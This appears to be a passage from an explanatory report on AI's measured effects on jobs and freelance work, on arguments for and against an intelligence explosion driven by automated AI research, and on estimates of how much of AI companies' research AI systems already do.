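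The productivity gains from using AI have probably been too small so far to see clearly in national figures, as Todd's check of forecasts suggested. Workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, according to the data Todd used. If AI cut the time for each of those tasks by a third, the same work would take 1.9% fewer hours. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's release, that would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This would be valuable, but productivity growth often varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

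### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US firms that together have over 26 million employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees in each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into five groups.

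Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

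This gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left jobs exposed to AI no more often than before, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, judging by records of how they use Anthropic's Claude. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with work they still do themselves.

Interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation, because central banks were raising them quickly when ChatGPT appeared. Software companies had hired freely while borrowing was cheap, and young programmers might have suffered even without AI. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and his colleagues accepted that rates affect employment in general but saw little evidence that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In the August update, they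 tested this by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how far employment growth for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations made comparable by | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Amount of work from home | 15.2 points |
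| Share of graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Education weakens the AI explanation much more, because exposed occupations employ many graduates and adjusting for this halves the gap. The last estimate in the table is so imprecise that the true gap could be zero.

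Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects jobs, because language models are strongest in the written knowledge that students learn. They also find a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which a slump in graduate hiring alone would not produce. But exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The researchers describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused, so the results do not show that AI has eliminated 19% of these jobs.

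### Do firms that use AI hire fewer people?

The Danish data show which employers use AI, unlike ADP's records. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay, hours and occupations up to December 2024. They compared how adopters and similar non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived. If pay rises by 6% in both groups, the estimated effect is zero. A change in interest rates that affects both groups equally also leaves the estimate unchanged.

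A Danish study found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the decline, at least up to the end of 2024.

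But this kind of comparison can miss some effects. If one translation agency adopts AI and takes half of its rival's customers, the rival might stop hiring even though it has never used AI, and comparing the two would make adoption look good for jobs. Firms may also hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve. The Danish records end before AI agents became good at long tasks, while the American gap has widened most recently.

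Work inside Danish firms had changed more than pay had. About 17% of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new kinds of task, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% of other users. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers, but they were too few to raise the average.

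Slow adoption therefore probably does not fully explain the small effects, since pay and staffing looked no different even at workplaces that had adopted chatbots thoroughly. These workplaces may have produced more, but Humlum and Vestergaard could not check because the available company accounts ended in 2022.

Economists at the ECB made a similar comparison using surveys from the second and fourth quarters of 2025. Among 3,500 firms, they found no overall difference in job creation or job cuts between those that used AI and those that did not, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026). Firms that used AI frequently were 4% more likely than average to hire. Another analysis, ECB (2026), found that firms making significant use of AI expected their employment to grow by 1.3 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did, after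 allowing for differences in industry, country and size. But AI may not be the reason for the hiring, because a firm that is doing well can afford both more AI and more staff.

Hiring can also rise overall while jobs for beginners fall. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) separates two effects of adopting AI. AI can make the whole firm more productive, so that it sells more and needs more people, and it can take over the tasks of particular kinds of worker. A software company might hire ten salespeople in the same year that it stops hiring junior programmers.

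### Newer and larger estimates

Most of these studies concern chatbots rather than agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) looks at agents, using 34.8 million US job postings by publicly listed companies. The study has no direct record of how much each company uses agents, so it treats a company as more exposed if its share price tends to move with the total weekly use of AI by agents. It measures that total with data covering about 2% of the world's AI use.

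At a company more exposed to AI agents than about five in six others, growth in job postings was 2.1% lower over the next six months than at an average company, and 3.2% lower over nine months. The difference was 4.7% in the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable programming agent. The lower growth was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant effect once the study accounted for agents.

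The timing and the concentration in junior jobs fit the ADP results. But share prices can move with the use of agents for several reasons. For example, investors may sell shares in a software company because they expect its customers to build their own programs with agents. If the company then hires fewer people, AI is responsible, even though no agent has done an employee's work. Job postings also measure intentions to hire rather than actual hiring.

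*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse of the ADP pattern. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and detected no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while the effect for top earners was not significant. These wage findings are hard to reconcile with the Danish results or with ADP's figures for base pay. Wages for low-paid service work had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so the later slowdown may have had little to do with AI.

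In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Freelancers

Freelance work can change faster than employment because clients can stop placing orders without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million contracts on the freelance platform Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. In those categories, freelancers' education, experience and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get the work, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients apparently cared less about freelancers'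 skill when AI could supply some of it.

Simple counts of projects show much steeper falls. According to 虎嗅网, the data firm Vollna found that in 2025 Upwork postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. Entry-level projects fell by a further 29.3% in the first half of 2026. But the overall market also fell by 19.1%, so a good deal of these declines probably has causes other than AI, such as clients moving to other platforms.

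Some freelance work has grown. In the first quarter of 2026, Upwork had 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but income per contract was 13% lower, so total income from these contracts rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, published with Upwork in November, also reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, though both companies have an interest in that finding. A translator who has lost small orders may not be able to do this new work, because clients ask for expert experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects.

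### Tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks of paid work give very different impressions of how much AI can do. One is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include writing a legal brief and a nursing care plan. For the published scores, other experts compared the AI's work on 220 of the tasks with a professional's, without knowing which was which.

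Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects had a median price of $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI has to do | One task, with instructions and files supplied | A whole project, which took a freelancer a median of 11.5 hours |
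| Best score at launch | Just under 50% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best later score | No OpenAI launch score for GPT-6 Astra | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The row for GPT-5.5 is the most informative because it shows the same model's scores on both tests. The GDPval score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and the other comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On the current list from Scale Labs, GPT-6 Astra scores 20.83% on the Remote Labor Index, just behind Opus 5.5. The best systems have gone from completing one project in 40 to about one in five. This is very fast progress, but they still fail at most projects.

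The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken people longer, and that they still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Most GDPval tasks involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index has many projects in video and three-dimensional design. In early tests, nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and over a third involved incomplete work.

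Some failures are hard to spot, both for automated judges and for clients who cannot assess the work. When asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An automated judge meant to replace the human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the humans did.

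Success on one project in five may not save a client much money. For most models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 of computing per project. If a client spends that much trying AI first on a $200 project, a 20% chance of success saves $40 on average, so the client loses $10 even before spending time checking the work. On a $600 project, the average saving is $120, and the attempt is worthwhile. Many attempts will cost less than $50, but a rising score may still change little until AI succeeds often enough for the savings to exceed the cost of trying it.

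Neither benchmark covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in both are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of entire professions. GDPval gives the AI one attempt with no client feedback, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing directly with clients. OpenAI makes a similar point about GDPval, noting that a lawyer may have to talk to a client before deciding whether a brief is the right approach.

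The tests can also understate AI's effect on demand for human work. Both compare AI's work with a professional's, but a café owner who used to pay $100 for a poster may accept a worse one for almost nothing. That may be why small freelance orders have declined even though AI still fails most of the Remote Labor Index.

### What an average can hide

In November 2022, 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in ADP's sample worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Because people that age make up less than 10% of the sample's employees, these young workers were under 6% of the total. A 19% shortfall among them reduces total employment by only about 1%, which is easy to miss when the total has grown by 6%. A hiring freeze is also less visible than a wave of layoffs. Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring in the United States instead of raising unemployment.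 Slower hiring can leave graduates without offers they would have received in 2022, even if people who already have jobs notice no change.

The figures support the claim that AI has changed little so far for most people in work, but not for everyone. They are also already old. ADP's data stop in June 2026, about three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when even the best AI agents could complete hardly any of the freelance projects. They now succeed in one in five attempts.

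## Why might one capable system lead quickly to far more capable ones?

At DealBook, Altman said he expected a long transition from AGI to superintelligence. The classic argument for a short one comes from I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument relies on repetition, with the second machine designing a third, the third a fourth, and so on.

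Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale of ability designs a successor that scores 110, but every later gain is half as large as the one before. The scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and so on but never reach 120, even though every machine designs a better one, as Good said. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process depends on something that AI cannot supply. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes Chollet among the critics who expect such limits, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement could lead to an explosion.

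### A workforce that improves itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out a modern version of Good's argument. Chan and Winter's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, as well as OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. Their version requires AI to be good only at AI research, while Good's required a machine that surpassed everyone at everything.

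When AI systems take over research tasks, they in effect enlarge the research workforce. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again because they do more of the tasks, do them faster or cost less to run.

A capable system could supply an enormous workforce of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, though the group's range is 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems, and that OpenAI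 would use none of its computing power to serve customers. But even if a day's research took 100 times as many tokens, there would be enough for 200,000 AI researchers.

When an AI improves the software used to train AI models, developers can use the improvement almost at once, in their next training run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a small early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If an AI designed a better chip, manufacturing it and building data centres for it would take years. Most of the debate is therefore about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software on the same computers.

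Karpathy is right that other technologies have feedback loops too, since engineers use existing computers to design new chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI is different because it could replace people in a growing share of the research, so each improvement would speed up more of the work that leads to the next. With earlier tools, research still depended on a human workforce that grew slowly. The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow a hundredfold.

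### Why is 1 the dividing line?

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing can do, and cumulative research effort is all the work put into the software so far.

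Suppose AI does all of the research, the stock of computers stays the same, and AI researchers never duplicate each other's work. If software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Say 100 units of research effort have gone into the software to date.

If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes another 100 units of effort and the one after that takes 200. The second doubling requires twice the work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time. If r is 2, the two doublings take 41 and 59 units. The second requires about 1.41 times the work with twice as many researchers, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the two doublings take 300 and 1,200 units. The second requires four times the work with twice as many researchers, so it takes twice as long.

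In general, each doubling takes 2 to the power 1/r times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do it:

$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}}=\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

The ratio is below 1 whenever r is above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives human population growth as an example. Twice as many people could farm twice as much, but they also found better ways to farm, so output more than doubled and the next doubling of the population came sooner.

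The table shows what happens if the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.35 times | Equal | 0.79 times |
| Second doubling | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 87 months | 6 months | 3 weeks |
| All ten doublings together | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |

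Progress continues in all three cases. With r at 0.7, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 27 years, with each doubling taking longer than the last. With r at 1.5, it takes a little over two years. The doubling times in that column (6 + 4.8 + 3.8 + 3 and so on) never total more than 6/(1 − 0.794), or about 29 months, no matter how many are included. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes this case mathematically as growth that diverges in finite time.

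No real process could follow the series to its end. The thirtieth doubling would take about five hours and leave software a billion times as efficient as at the start. But running and testing a new system takes time, and any task must require some minimum amount of computing. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 for such reasons, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinite part of the curve to occur. A curve of this kind may still describe the early stages well, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run out of food. Even ten doublings would make software a thousand times as efficient.

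Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity on a particular date. It reaches infinity only if the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, shrinks towards zero. Suppose instead that every generation takes three months, and that the first multiplies software efficiency by two, the second by four, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After a year, software is more than 32,000 times as efficient, yet the total is finite on every future date. The distinction would hardly matter to someone living through that year, so disproving a mathematical singularity does not make a rapid takeoff unlikely.

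### What is r for AI research?

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so economists estimate r from past data. If growth is steady, they can divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, and the intervals for the other two areas include values well below 1.

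In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of Chan's co-authors, assumed that AI had fully automated its own research and asked whether progress would then speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimates of r as ranging from 1 to 4, where values above 1 mean that progress accelerates. It also lists a study of computer chess with a central estimate of 0.83, so the historical evidence does not always favour acceleration.

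These figures already allow for diminishing returns, the most familiar reason to doubt an explosion. In fields such as computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. AI also has easy gains that can be made only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. If r is above 1, a workforce growing as fast as software efficiency would more than offset the diminishing returns.

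Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if r stayed near the average of the three central estimates and nothing else slowed progress. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. What takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation uses an average in which doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. That would be strange, since people working on a problem at the same time tend to duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu's model and Tadepalli's model both rule out such a large gain. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace, and r stayed the same, a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, and duplicated work would delay it further. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on how well researchers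 can work in parallel.

The estimates could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated the amount of research in a field by counting the people who had published papers in it, which is a rough measure. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true r might be higher. It might also be lower, because companies were rapidly buying more computers throughout the period, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra hardware. Ho and Whitfill blame flawed data and models for much of the disagreement among experts, and they want laboratories to run experiments.

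### More researchers or better ones?

Calculations based on r alone treat a more capable researcher as equal to a larger number of weaker ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord similarly says that a model in which software only becomes cheaper to run describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

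Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast the whole laboratory can progress, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the number of AI researchers stays the same, because that number grows through efficiency gains. A laboratory with enough computing power for 1,000 AI researchers then has to spread them over more and more tasks.

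Tadepalli measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a given probability. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, the horizon for 50% success has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power, which could not be relied on in a software explosion.

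He then compares both kinds of progress with the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. Capability has a return of 3.45, far above the 1 needed for an explosion. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year, only a little faster than staff numbers, which gives a return of 1.07. If that return were just 6% or 7% lower, his model would not produce an explosion.

Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability improved fast enough in 37%, and only efficiency did in 7%. Neither condition held in the remaining 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are poor and he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

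The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of the rate vary widely. One is that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a science test falls by more than two-thirds a year. Another, which includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is a gain of about 9% a year.

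The capability condition may also be less certain than it looks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But when the Center for AI Safety tested AI on freelance projects, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. If some short research tasks are also very hard for AI, a rising time horizon will overstate how much of the research AI can take over. On the other hand, an AI with better judgement than any human researcher adds little in his model, because it counts only as a more efficient way of doing tasks that people can already do.

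### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli leaves out what may be the most serious obstacle, the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas. If a laboratory had enough computers for ten large experiments a month, a million AI researchers could choose the ten most promising ideas and design the tests carefully, but they would still get only ten results a month.

Whitfill and Wu studied how far research labour can replace computing power. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to this by using far more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

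Their first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used 2.58% more computing per employee. If the elasticity is above 1, a growing AI workforce could make up for a shortage of computing power, so an explosion would be possible if the returns to research were also high enough.

In the second model, only experiments near the scale of the largest current models count. The largest models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages, yet companies have kept paying for them. The elasticity in this model is therefore about zero, which means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of human researchers could also cause one. Whitfill and Wu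 consider that implausible.

So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The first result is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. If that ratio changed much over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

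One reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale predict what will work in the largest models, a laboratory with the resources for one full-scale test can instead run a thousand small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already make some predictions from very small models. But if this thousandfold advantage doesn't grow, it only gives the laboratory a better starting point. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting from small tests to escape the limit.

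A fixed stock of computers may also limit which improvements are useful. Tadepalli cites a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that help mainly in very large models contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only about 2.6. If future ideas are like this, an automated laboratory could discover excellent algorithms that are of little use until new data centres are built. An explosion is still possible, because AI could turn to ideas that suit the computers it has, but nobody knows how many such ideas exist.

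### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI progress depends on data as well as algorithms, and models have already been trained on much of what people have written. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have addressed this by having models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed.

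AI research suits this method fairly well. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, the same process may take weeks of laboratory work and give an ambiguous answer. A shortage of data might therefore do little to stop AI from getting better at AI research but greatly slow its progress in other fields.

Bottleneck tasks are another obstacle, as they are in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of building a model than with others, which would make progress come in spurts. If half the cost of training a model went on a process that AI could not improve, AI could at most double efficiency. The spurt would then end unless AI had learned to improve that process too.

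The usual reply is that the list of tasks AI cannot do keeps getting shorter. Davidson and three colleagues show that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues cite this result but call the evidence indirect, since nobody has data on which research tasks will be automated last. A single weakness, such as poor judgement about which questions are worth asking, could outweigh AI's strength at many other tasks.

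Finally, some steps take time. A large training run can last three months or more, and adding researchers does not shorten it. In the example with r at 1.5, the fifth doubling takes 2.4 months, so by then the laboratory would need improvements faster than it could train new models from scratch. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and that each new system may take more resources to check than the last.

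Developers can get around long training runs by training an existing model further, writing better software to run it, or making training more efficient so that a shorter run reaches the same level of ability. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far these methods can go. Even a three-month cycle would allow four generations a year, so it would be a weak safeguard if each generation were much better than the last.

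### Is the loop strong enough yet?

AI progress could start to accelerate before AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for progress to keep speeding up without more people or computers, each one-point gain on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI abilities would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on that index than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

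Each point has so far raised productivity by an estimated 9%. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. A 9% rise per point, compounded 16 times, gives roughly a factor of four. The true figure is likely to be lower, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains and writing code faster does not speed up all of research equally. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, so the current effect may be above the average. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

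Even then, the resulting systems might be far more capable only at certain things. The loop depends on AI that is good at improving AI software, and this work resembles mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check answers. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration in this kind of work alone is more likely in the near term than general acceleration. The result would be too narrow to count as superintelligence, but it could still lead there, for example if a system searching for better algorithms found a way for AI to learn unfamiliar jobs from very few examples.

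## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

By autumn 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did a growing share of research tasks from a short instruction. People still chose the questions and decided which results to pursue. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but little of the evidence for that estimate is public.

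### What the companies measure

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to Chan and colleagues, the share was in the low single digits in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026.

People who write only a tenth of their code by hand do not necessarily get ten times as much done, because AI also writes code that nobody would have written by hand, such as a throwaway program to plot one graph. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because so much of it would be easy to produce and of little value. The amount of code is no better a measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its code output per engineer was eight times its earlier level in the second quarter of 2026 and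 over 45 times its 2024 level in the third. Research surely did not speed up fivefold in three months, though the two figures may have been calculated differently.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

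Work counts as "AI-led" if AI does most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

A Claude model may overrate Claude's work, and the list of tasks may omit decisions that leave few written records. The threshold can also exaggerate change. In an extreme case, AI might have done 45% of the work in a quarter of all tasks in February and 55% in August. The AI-led share would rise from zero to 25%, although AI had taken over only another 2.5% of the total work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures.

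OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than code contributions or experiment counts. A November update also covers how researchers divide their time and how much the company uses agents relative to what it spends on staff.

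Google has said only that its staff use AI, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. This could be true at almost any level of automation, since an engineer who asks a chatbot one question a day uses AI but still does nearly all of the work.

Outside these counts, the results are uneven. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be looser than at the main conference. But GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

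### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizons can be compared across companies because METR gives the same tasks to each company's models. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research. They then gave the tasks to AI models and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the AI may finish them much faster.

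METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. On the new data, according to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months. Tadepalli gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and Chan and colleagues give about three months since 2024. These estimates differ largely because they cover different periods. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, takes up a sizable part of spending on compute. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over only while that spending is a small part of its budget.

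In June 2026, Anthropic reported that METR had estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to be at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's existing tasks are therefore becoming too limited to measure the most capable models.

METR's results for three models from the winter of 2025–26 show that the horizon is much shorter if the AI has to succeed more often.

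| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6.6 hours | 55 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 6.5 hours | 47 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

虎嗅网 gave the figures for Opus 4.6 as GPT-6 Astra's, probably by mistake.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds and horizons double every four months, AI will reach 80% reliability on 12-hour tasks a little over a year after it reaches 50%. At 80% reliability, it would still fail one task in five. The curve that passes through both of Opus 4.6's figures reaches 90% success for tasks of about 18 minutes.

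A researcher can often tolerate such failures. If an AI agent tries ten ways to make a program faster and six do not work, a quick test will show which four to keep. An accountant cannot file ten versions of the same tax return and keep the best one. This is one reason AI might speed up its own development well before it can be trusted with much ordinary office work.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

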